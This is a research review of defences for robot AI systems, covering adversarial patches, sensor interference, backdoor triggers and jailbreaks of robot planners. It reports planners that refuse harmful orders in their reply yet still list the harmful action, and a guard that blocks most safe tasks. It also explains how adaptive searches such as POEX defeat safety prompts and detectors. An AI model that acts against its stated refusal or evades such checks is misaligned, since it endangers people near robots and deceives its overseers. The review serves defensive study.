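Xu and colleagues noticed that patches computed to attack VLA models often look a little like robot arms. They suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, because an arm fills much of nearly every training image. A patch can exploit this by making the model locate the arm in the wrong place.

It can't change where the arm really is, and the robot can work that out without a camera. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* builds a defence on this fact. Sensors in the joints report their angles. From these, the arm's dimensions and the camera's known position, a program calculates which regions of the image should contain the robot. It then scores how closely the encoder's output for each region resembles its usual output for the robot, and how closely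 it resembles the background. The mismatch between the two maps is

D = √(Σ πₖ dₖ²)

where πₖ is region k's share of the robot-like evidence and dₖ is its distance from the nearest region where the robot should be. If all the evidence lies on the real arm, D is 0. If a tenth of it lies on a patch ten regions away, D is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2. The program treats a high D as a sign of attack. It then hides the regions outside the arm that contribute most to the mismatch, one after another, until D returns to normal or it reaches a limit.

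The designers set the alarm threshold without using attacks. They added random patches to clean images and chose a threshold that raised false alarms on fewer than 5% of them. At that threshold, the detector caught 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, also from 2024. It raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean images on OpenVLA and 0.9% on π0. At the 1.7% rate, a 220-step task would produce about four false alarms, but each one hides part of the picture without stopping the arm.

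The consistency check most clearly outperformed its rivals when the attacker added a picture of a second robot arm. The researchers measured detection by the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. On OpenVLA, four of the five rival detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.53, because an ordinary-looking arm has none of the strange textures they look for. The fifth scored 0.78, and the consistency check scored 0.97. In a factory where two identical arms work side by side, however, the second arm might well cause a false alarm. A knocked camera can also cause one, since the check often detected a rotation of only three degrees. That is useful for maintenance but doesn't mean anyone has attacked the robot.

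Averaged over the attacks and task sets, the defence restored most of the lost performance.

| Model | No attack, no defence | No attack, with defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, eight attacks | 68% | 68% | 1% | 62% |
| π0, four attacks | 92% | 92% | 56% | 89% |

Each figure is the share of simulated tasks completed. At the detection rates above, including any missed attacks would change the averages only a little.

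The researchers also tested two adaptive attacks on OpenVLA, using one method of computing patches and one LIBERO task set. The first tried to misdirect the arm while leaving the robot's appearance intact. The second included D in the search, to find patches that did damage without raising the alarm. In both cases, strong patches remained detectable, and patches that escaped detection did about as much damage as random noise. In Xu and colleagues' tests, however, random noise raised OpenVLA's failures on that task set from 14% to 35%, which would be enough for some saboteurs.

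An attacker could also change how the model perceives the target without altering the robot's image, for example by making one bowl look like another. The designers concede that their check would miss this, but argue that such a patch requires detailed knowledge of the task and so is less likely to work on other robots. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants one patch to work everywhere, but someone sabotaging a particular production line would know its task well.

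A real WidowX arm running OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and 5 of 20 with one. With the defence added, the robot completed the task in 16 of 20 attacked trials, and the defence detected the patch in all 20. The patch was a standard type, computed without taking the defence into account. With only 20 trials, the true share of missed attacks could be as high as 14%.

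A company can add this check without retraining its model, but the check needs access to the encoder's internal signals, an accurate camera calibration and joint readings that nobody has falsified. After an alarm, the program has to process noisy copies of the image and rerun the encoder each time it hides another region. This extra processing happens at a time when the arm may need to react quickly.

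### Sensor interference and guaranteed limits

An attacker can interfere with a robot's sensors without placing anything in its workspace. In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied six attacks on cameras and two on microphones. Aiming light at a camera, for instance, corrupts the image before any software receives it. The team simulated the physics of each attack to test many models and settings, then confirmed the attacks on real robots.

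Lu and colleagues' defence trains the VLA model on simulated interference. They report that this makes the model more robust while preserving its normal performance, but their summary gives no rates for either claim and mentions real-robot tests only for the attacks. As in image recognition, such training may not protect against other types of attack, so the most useful missing figure is the model's performance under a ninth kind of interference that it wasn't trained on. Defences that look for a small suspicious region may not help here, because glare can spread over the whole image.

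*CertVLA* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee against patches and altered surface textures up to a fixed size. It masks different parts of the image and compares the movements that the model proposes for each version. If one of the masks covers the whole patch, at least one proposed movement is unaffected by it. Any movement that CertVLA certifies is provably close to one that the model would have chosen with the attack erased.

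This holds even against an adaptive attacker, provided the patch stays within the size limit. It doesn't ensure that the movement is correct, since OpenVLA makes plenty of mistakes even without an attack. The program also has to run the VLA model several times for each decision, and the designers of the consistency check criticise it for needing so much computation.

### Finding and erasing a backdoor's trigger

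Backdoors need separate defences, because retraining the encoder against patches may not remove them. The buyer of a finished model usually can't inspect its training data either.

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied two backdoors, BadVLA and INFUSE. INFUSE is designed to survive further training on clean data by the buyer. In both cases, a visible trigger changed the model's internal signals in a recognisable way. Normally, the model is more certain about some parts of the scene than others. When the trigger appeared, its uncertainty became almost uniform across the image, and the region around the trigger gained influence in the later layers, where the model selects an action.

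TrustVLA looks for these signs while the robot works. It first combines several measures of uncertainty into a score R, using a small set of clean runs to set the normal limit τ. When R exceeds τ, the program lists small regions that gained influence in the later layers. It temporarily masks each candidate region S and recalculates the score. It accepts a region as the trigger only if

R(image with S masked) ≤ τ

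The program then paints over the region using the surrounding scene and sends the repaired image to the model. The masking step prevents the program from erasing a cup merely because the model's attention is focused on it. If no region of up to about 6% of the image passes the test, TrustVLA reports a problem without attempting a repair.

In LIBERO, the BadVLA backdoor reduced OpenVLA's task success from 97% to zero whenever the trigger was in view. TrustVLA restored it to 90%, and clean task success stayed at 97%. Each of the four task sets had 500 episodes with the trigger and 500 without. The paper's ASR, which averaged 7.0% with the defence, works out as

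ASR = 1 − (success with trigger / success without trigger)

so it doesn't count the robot's ordinary failures as attacks. Heavy JPEG compression and random noise left the ASR at 100%. That agrees with AttackVLA, in which random changes to the image made no difference to another backdoor.

The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Fu and colleagues say that TrustVLA doesn't guarantee recovery from adaptive attacks, from triggers that affect the whole image, such as a colour filter, or from triggers that are part of the task. The last exception is easy to exploit, because if the trigger is the cup that the robot has to pick up, painting over it also removes the target. An attacker who trains the backdoor could also train it to keep the uncertainty looking normal, and nobody has tested how much that would weaken the attack.

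Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, describe a similar defence called Bera. It uses about a fifth of the robot's successful runs as a reference and flags image regions whose internal signals lie far from the normal range. It also sorts regions into six groups by the attention they receive in the later layers and picks the group that receives the most attention. Bera treats only the regions that both steps pick out as a trigger. A separately trained program then rebuilds that part of the image, and the VLA model chooses its movement from the rebuilt image.

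Requiring both signs should reduce the risk of erasing something harmless. The designers chose six groups to match the six joints of the robot's arm, but there is no obvious reason why attention to a picture should divide into the same number of groups.

Bera is the only backdoor defence here with results from real robots. Its designers tested it on a desktop robot with two arms and a camera on its head, and on two humanoids. They report that it greatly reduced attack success while preserving normal performance. The method doesn't depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor, but that doesn't show it would withstand an attacker who knows how it finds triggers. TrustVLA and Bera share several designers and a central assumption, that a trigger is compact and attracts attention in the later layers. A backdoor that broke this assumption could evade both.

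### Which results rest on the simulator

Each entry in the table below gives the hardest attack in its setting, so "adaptive" under simulation means the grade (adaptive attacks, simulation). CertVLA is not in the table because its guarantee comes from a proof, not a test.

| Defence | Simulation | Moving robot |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression and blurring | Fixed | – |
| The guard in *RedVLA* | Fixed | – |
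| Encoder retraining by Xu and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed, in another team's test |
| SARF and VLAGuard | Adaptive | Fixed |
| Consistency check | Adaptive, on OpenVLA only | Fixed |
| Training against sensor interference | Fixed | – |
| TrustVLA | Fixed | – |
| Bera | – | Fixed |

The evidence for compression and blurring, the *RedVLA* guard and TrustVLA's protection of OpenVLA comes only from LIBERO. All the results against adaptive attacks, including VLAGuard's 25.9% failure rate, also come only from LIBERO and cover only OpenVLA.

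In LIBERO, researchers usually paste a patch into the camera image digitally, so it can't crease, catch the light or slip out of view as it could in a real workshop. Xu and colleagues gave models with two cameras a separate patch for each camera, because they couldn't make a single patch line up in both views as the wrist moved. These simplifications may be why attacks look stronger in simulation. The attention-drawing patch made OpenVLA fail every simulated task, but on the PiPER arm the model still succeeded in 23% of trials.

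That difference doesn't mean a defence will also do better on a real arm, because dim light and an awkward camera angle can weaken the defence as well as the patch. Researchers could settle this by computing a patch against the defended model, printing it and putting it in front of the arm. None of these studies clearly reports such a test, although Yin and Zhang already had recomputed patches, printed patches and an arm.

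## Deciding whether a language-model result holds for a robot

A company choosing a defence for its fruit-sorting robot will find many more test results for software agents than for robots, and the tests on software agents often use attacks that are harder to resist. Only some of these results apply to the robot, and the following six questions help identify which. They are in this order because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

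### Six questions about the robot and the attack

Research on prompt injection is relevant when an attack enters as readable text, as a printed note or a spoken command does. Adversarial patches, glare in the camera and false distance readings contain no instruction, so evidence about them has to come from work on image recognition and sensors.

A defence that relies on separating instructions from data can work only as well as the robot's software can identify untrusted content in its sensor input. When a software agent receives an email through a tool, the program that calls the tool can label the whole email as untrusted before the model reads it. A robot's camera, however, may capture the company's own basket labels and an intruder's note in a single image, and its microphone may pick up the operator and a stranger together. AuthGuard-R labels everything from the camera as "camera", but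 that doesn't show who wrote each word.

Whether a language-model result holds for a robot depends partly on whether the robot must sometimes obey text in its surroundings. An agent that summarises email loses little by ignoring every instruction in the messages, but a delivery robot has to take notice of a wet-floor sign. Masking is an option if the robot never needs to obey such text. Otherwise, the company also needs to know how often the robot still follows genuine signs.

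A defence that inspects a language model's plan can carry over to a robot only if the robot's model also produces one. A planner's function calls resemble a software agent's tool calls, so a program can compare each one with what the user has allowed. A vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs only small movements, which a program can't check against a rule about permitted destinations.

A safety check may take too long for a robot that is already moving. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, a system that compares a software agent's tool calls with written rules in about 40 milliseconds. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels two centimetres in that time. RoboGuard's checks took an average of 7.6 seconds per task in one simulated household, during which the same robot would travel 3.8 metres. A planner can usually wait for the check before the robot starts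 moving, which only delays the task, but a VLA model that is adjusting the robot's grip can't pause that long for each movement.

A refusal that is safe for a software agent may be dangerous for a robot. When a software agent refuses, the result is usually something like an unsent email. A robot that halts may block an emergency exit or leave a patient without medicine, and an attacker may want that to happen. If stopping is dangerous, the company needs to test what the robot does instead.

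A fruit sorter with a planner closely resembles an email agent because the note is readable, the robot needn't obey it, the plan can be inspected, and the arm can wait or stop. A car reading road signs differs in at least three ways, because it has to obey some signs, has little time, and can't always stop safely. A result from a software agent is therefore much better evidence for the fruit sorter than for the car.

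### Refusing in words and acting anyway

When a chatbot refuses a request, its reply is the only output that matters. The planners tested in BadRobot produced both a spoken reply and a list of actions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the two could conflict. In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo was ordered to attack someone with a knife. It apologised and declined in its reply, but still listed the movement in the field that the robot's control software reads. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to safety training that contains more ordinary language than code.

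An attack that exploits the gap between a model's replies and its actions raised the rate of harmful actions from 25% to 66% on GPT-4-turbo, a 2023 model, and from 24% to 54% on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. These figures don't show how often the model politely refused while taking a harmful action, but anyone who scored only the replies would have counted some of these attacks as successes for the defence.

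Tests borrowed from chatbots can also make a robot look safer than it is, because their attacks may not suit robots. Zhang and colleagues tried 100 jailbreak prompts of five kinds, which people had circulated for use on chatbots, on the GPT-4-turbo planner. The harmful actions succeeded in only 1% to 14% of cases, depending on the kind of prompt, compared with 25% for plain requests. Many of the prompts gave the model a new role that clashed with its role as a robot, so it might agree to the request but produce no actions.

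In *POEX*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how often jailbreaks produce harmful plans that a robot can execute, rather than just harmful text. They wrote 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks for a simulated arm and tried three jailbreaks designed for chatbots. One of them, GCG, adds computed text to a request. On Ministral 8B, GCG succeeded in 100% of tasks by the usual chatbot scoring, but produced harmful plans that the robot could execute in only 55%. The corresponding figures were 74% and 55% on Qwen2.5 7B, and 56% and 17% on Llama 3 8B (all three are 2024 models). The plans that the robot couldn't execute called functions that didn't exist or put the steps in an impossible order. In their survey of attacks on planners, Huang and colleagues give the same reason why chatbot jailbreaks do poorly on robots.

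The chatbot scoring also missed failures. It recorded no successes for another jailbreak, TAP, on Qwen2.5, although a third of the plans were harmful and executable. TAP hadn't helped the attacker, since the same planner produced such plans for 44% of plain requests. But a developer who relied on the score would have wrongly reported that the planner resisted every TAP attack.

Three things have to happen before an accepted request causes physical harm:

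P(harm) = P(planner accepts) × P(plan is executable, given that it accepts) × P(robot succeeds, given an executable plan)

A chatbot test measures only the first factor, and sometimes badly. Lu and colleagues' "execution success rate" goes no further than the second factor, because it scores written plans. They measured the whole chain in a smaller test on a Franka arm and a Unitree G1 humanoid, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. They tried six harmful instructions ten times each on each robot, and succeeded in 33 of 60 trials on the arm and 43 of 60 on the humanoid. Most of the failures were mechanical, such as a gripper missing its object.

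Most published defences leave out the later factors. Gong and colleagues found that defences against jailbreaks, prompt injection and hostile instructions often come from work on text-only models. The designers typically check whether the model refuses or gives a safe-looking reply, but don't follow the plan through to the robot's movements. Gong and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough evidence that these defences work on robots. Their conclusion is fair, because a defence could pass such a test while the robot's action list remained harmful.

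### Whether safety training carries over

Lu and colleagues gave plain harmful instructions to 20 models, most of them from 2024 or 2025. With the prompt that robot developers normally use, which tells the model to write robot code and supplies examples, the models accepted an average of 88%. When the prompt only told them to turn requests into actions, they accepted 43%. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted every harmful instruction with the robot prompt but only 3% with the simpler one. The models evidently still had much of their safety training, but the robot prompt overrode it. Lu and colleagues also point out that safety training has concentrated on subjects such as hate speech, while an order to pour something on the floor contains no alarming words.

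Adding safety rules to the robot prompt reduced the average rate of executable harmful plans from 76% to 31%, but it also reduced average success on harmless tasks from 91% to 79%. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Harmful plans, usual prompt → with safety rules | Harmless tasks, usual prompt → with safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 93% → 9% | 100% → 95% |
| GPT-4o | 87% → 0% | 97% → 14% |
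| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% → 4% | 100% → 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% → 63% | 100% → 93% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70% → 85% | 97% → 93% |

The same rules worked well on GPT-4-turbo, made GPT-4o nearly useless and made Gemma 2 slightly more dangerous. A result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one from the same company.

POEX is also an attack, which searches for text to add to a request and keeps the versions that lead to executable plans. Lu and colleagues ran the search with the safety rules in place, so it was adaptive. The rate of executable harmful plans rose from 31% to 83% on Ministral 8B, from 44% to 75% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 3% to 24% on Llama 3 8B. The safety prompt's grade is therefore (adaptive attacks, model output only). The search is also the closest robot counterpart to those that defeated prompt-based defences for software agents. The attacker didn't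 need access to the robot's own model, since texts computed on the three open models, taken together, raised the rate on GPT-4-turbo from 9% to 53%.

Teaching a model more about the physical world is another way to fill the gaps in its safety training. Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, after extra training on experiences from a virtual environment. The success rate of reworded requests fell from 60% to 49%, but that of role-play attacks rose from 40% to 46%. The training may have improved the model's understanding of consequences without strengthening its tendency to refuse.

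VLA models are a harder case because they give no reply in which they could refuse. Jones and colleagues (2025) applied language-model attacks to them to see whether safety training carries over. According to Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety, the attacks could produce any movement the tested models could output, and the effect often lasted for many steps. This suggests that the underlying language model's safety training gave little protection. But attacks of this kind don't work equally well on every VLA model. AttackVLA reported very different results for OpenVLA and π0-fast.

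CEE, a defence from 2025, borrows another technique from language-model safety. It steers a planner towards safe behaviour by adjusting its internal representations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, as it runs. This needs no retraining, but it does need access to those numbers, so a company that rents a closed model can't use it. Tests of this type of defence should score the action list as well as the reply, because the planners in BadRobot could refuse a request in the reply and still list the actions to carry it out.

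### Detectors trained on chatbot attacks

Companies that moderate chatbots already have detectors for harmful requests, and Lu and colleagues tried several on successful POEX attacks. Llama Guard 3, a 2024 filter from Meta, blocked fewer than 3% of harmless instructions but caught only 20% to 46% of the attacks, depending on the planner. A classifier from the HarmBench project caught 80% to 98% when it also received the context, but it blocked 52% to 95% of harmless instructions, so neither detector would be much use on a working robot.

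*Preventing Robotic Jailbreaking via Multimodal Domain Adaptation* (Marchiori, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) examines whether domain adaptation could fix this. Its detector, J-DAPT, checks each command and the accompanying camera images before they reach the planner. CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions, turns both into lists of numbers, which a small classifier labels safe or unsafe. The training data contained 28,000 jailbreaks aimed at general-purpose models and thousands of ordinary questions about pictures, but no attacks on robots.

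Without adaptation, such classifiers did little better than guessing, which would score 50%.

| Setting | Command only | Command and images |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | 56% | 52% |
| Self-steering boat | 73% | 53% |
| Robot dog on a building site | 57% | 58% |

J-DAPT first learns which parts of an image bear on the command, instead of simply joining the two lists of numbers. It then adapts the general examples, using harmless recordings from the robot's own setting. Examples that resemble the recordings receive more weight, and a standard method called CORAL transforms each general example x:

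x′ = x · C_general^(−1/2) · C_robot^(1/2)

Each C is a covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. The first multiplication removes the covariance of the general data, and the second imposes the covariance of the robot's data. With both changes, J-DAPT caught an average of 98.85% of attacks. Either change alone gave much less consistent results.

This is good evidence that general attack data can help to protect a robot, but the test may have been too easy. Other models wrote all the unsafe commands, while the safe driving questions came from existing collections, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise a style of writing. There is some sign of this in the driving test, where accuracy was 0% when Marchiori and colleagues replaced CLIP with another model, BLIP. They note that swapping the labels would make accuracy perfect, so the adapted detector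 had separated the two groups completely without learning which one was dangerous.

RoboPAIR generated the jailbreaks by searching for prompts that worked on the planner, without trying to evade the detector, so J-DAPT's grade is (fixed attacks, model output only). The attackers also couldn't alter the robot's surroundings, so the test doesn't cover instructions written on signs or notes.

J-DAPT needs about 0.08 seconds per command. Marchiori and colleagues compared it with general-purpose models that ran on a desktop graphics card and judged the same commands. Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL answered in one to three seconds but were right at most about a fifth of the time. Larger Gemma 3 models were always right but took 10 to 17 seconds with all the video frames. The fastest accurate model took roughly 0.8 seconds, about ten times as long as J-DAPT. That delay is too long for a car but acceptable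 for a robot about to start sorting fruit.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* directly compares Llama Guard 3 Vision, which comes from chatbot moderation, with guards designed for agents or robots. The study applied five jailbreaks to 300 hazardous household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o as the planner. The first two guards below read only the text of the command.

| Guard | Attacks it never interrupted | Attacks that caused the hazard | Checking time per safe task |
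|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.7% | – |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 40.0% | 20.1% | Under 1 s |
| EMBGuard | 33.1% | 19.7% | Under 1 s |
| RoboGuard | 82.1% | 23.9% | 7.6 s |
| AgentSpec | 80.5% | 35.6% | About 0 s |
| MADRA | 22.1% | 13.4% | 9.7 s |
| RoboSafe | 7.2% | 5.8% | 22.8 s |

Llama Guard, which was built for chatbots, did almost as well on average as EMBGuard, which was built for robots, but the two failed on different attacks. Llama Guard missed 67% of the requests reworded to hide their purpose, compared with 35% for EMBGuard. On RoboPAIR's requests, Llama Guard missed 15% and EMBGuard missed 65%. One likely reason is that RoboPAIR's texts resemble the chatbot jailbreaks covered in Llama Guard's training, whereas a reworded request may contain only ordinary household words. A company could reasonably run both guards, since each takes less than a second.

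RoboGuard interrupted attacks less often than any other guard in the table, yet it halved the number of hazards, which shows why the final outcome matters. The paper attributes the reduction to RoboGuard's corrected plans, but by the paper's own definition the guard took no action in 82% of attacks, so the reason is unclear.

Both detector studies found that adding camera images could make a text-based detector worse. When Llama Guard checked finished plans, the share of attacks it missed rose from 44% to 66% when the image was included. EMBGuard's miss rate rose from 38% to 66%. A picture of a normal kitchen may make a dangerous command look more ordinary. J-DAPT avoided the problem, but it had to be trained to combine text and images.

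Results don't always carry over from one robot test to another, either. RoboSafe's designers reported that planners still completed 89% of safe tasks with their gate. In this benchmark, RoboSafe blocked 91% of safe instructions, and the planner completed only 11% of the tasks, compared with 65% without a guard. None of the attacks in the benchmark were adapted to the guards, so the comparison is graded (fixed attacks, simulation).

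### Which results carry over

In the table, "shown" means that robot studies found the same thing as studies of software agents. "Plausible" means the mechanism should work the same way in robots, but the decisive test is missing. "Doubtful" means something about robots undermines the mechanism.

| Defence or lesson | Shown in software agents | Measured on robots | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
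| Prompt warnings | Small benefit, and adaptive searches usually get past them | Fixed printed notes fell to between 0% and 7%, while POEX's search largely defeated a safety prompt | Shown for jailbreaks, plausible for printed notes |
| Detectors | Some stop every fixed attack, but searches get past them | Llama Guard 3 missed over half of POEX's attacks, and J-DAPT caught about 99% of fixed attacks after adaptation | Doubtful without adaptation, untested against adaptive attacks with it |
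| Second model as a judge | A search got past Data Sentinel, which uses a second model, every time | A second check cut fixed notes from 27% to 4% on GPT-4o, and another cut a backdoor from 83% to 20% | Plausible, including the weakness to adaptive attacks |
| Training to separate instructions from data | StruQ and Meta SecAlign resist fixed attacks but not searches | No result in the robot studies above | Untested |
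| Limits on what untrusted data can trigger | CaMeL stops nearly all fixed attacks, and Omega's rules cut data theft from 99.5% to 0% | AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 forbidden changes, without a moving robot | Plausible for planners, doubtful for VLA models |
| Adaptive attacks reveal weaknesses that fixed attacks miss | Most of twelve defences went from near 0% to over 90% | Large rise for a safety prompt, small rise for RoboGuard, little change for two patch defences in simulation | Shown, but the size of the rise varies |

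Training a model to separate instructions from data is the defence with the least evidence from robots. StruQ depends on putting the two in different fields of a prompt, and a photograph has no such fields. Developers could train a planner to treat every word in an image as data, but the planner would then ignore real warnings too. A useful experiment would be to train a vision-language planner on both hostile and genuine signs, then search for new hostile signs that fool it.

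A second model may also have to judge whether the robot has finished its task. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports that misleading log entries can sway such judges, but it found no study that tested whether text in the scene can do the same. An obvious test would be to leave a note in the scene saying that the fruit is already sorted.

Among the untested combinations, the case for a result carrying over to robots is strongest for limits on what untrusted data can trigger, because a program can compare two destinations the same way for a delivery as for an email. The comparison fails if the robot's scene description is false or if a VLA model never names a destination. Liu and colleagues also list a gate that checks the source of claims passed between robots and independently verifies the claims, though it was tested in simulation.

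### Whether a planner is just another agent with tools

Some of the evidence favours treating a robot's planner as an ordinary software agent. Both read text and reply with function calls, and developers often use the same models for both. They also share weaknesses. Text that imitated a system message worked on both trained software agents and RIPA's simulated robot. Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, found that writing a company's rules into a software agent's prompt didn't reliably prevent violations. Adding a guard trained on examples cut the attack success rate by a further 40% to 44%, with fewer false stops. Lu and colleagues found that safety rules in a robot's prompt were similarly unreliable. On this view, it would be a mistake to wait for robot-specific proof before distrusting a defence that failed on software agents.

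The opposing view is that the physical world changes what counts as success for both attacker and defender. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) argues that the attacker aims to cause harmful actions rather than harmful text, so an attack must also fit the robot's functions and physical limits. Li and colleagues, in their broad survey of embodied AI, add that robots act on uncertain sensor readings and incomplete knowledge, among people whose behaviour keeps changing. Robots also encounter signs, which have no clear equivalent in an inbox. In CHAI, the choice of colours nearly tripled a sign's success rate, and a robot can't ignore every sign it sees.

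Even a software agent's permissions depend on context. In Shang and colleagues' tests, every violation used a tool that the agent was allowed to use, so a guard had to examine the details of each call. A robot's guard must do the same with less reliable information. Moving an arm forward ten centimetres may be safe or dangerous depending on whether someone has just leaned over the table, so the guard cannot rely on a list of permitted functions.

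If a defence fails in a software agent, there is good reason to expect it to fail in a robot planner that reads the same kind of text, because the attacker needs only the weakness they share. Attacking the robot is harder because the planner must produce a plan the robot can execute, but POEX and RoboPAIR both overcame this by including executability in their searches. A defence that succeeds in a software agent is less likely to succeed in a robot, because the robot can also be attacked in other ways, such as through forged sensor readings, and the defence itself can cause harm by delaying the robot or stopping it suddenly.

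The strongest objection to assuming that a language model's failures carry over to a robot is that an attacker can't try hundreds of notes in front of a factory robot without being noticed. But as with software agents, the attacker may be able to practise on a copy, by photographing a similar table and testing notes on the same model. This is harder if the attacker doesn't know the robot's model, prompt and camera position.

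The choice of model matters in either case. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports up to a 4.8-fold difference between models in how often they proposed forbidden actions under ROSClaw, a system that checks a robot's proposed actions against configurable safety limits. A comparison between a software agent and a robot should therefore use the same model for both. Researchers could give both the same defence, search equally long for hostile emails to the agent and hostile notes to the robot, and compare how often the attacks succeed. None of the studies above made this comparison, although the photographs, benchmarks and search programs it would need already exist.
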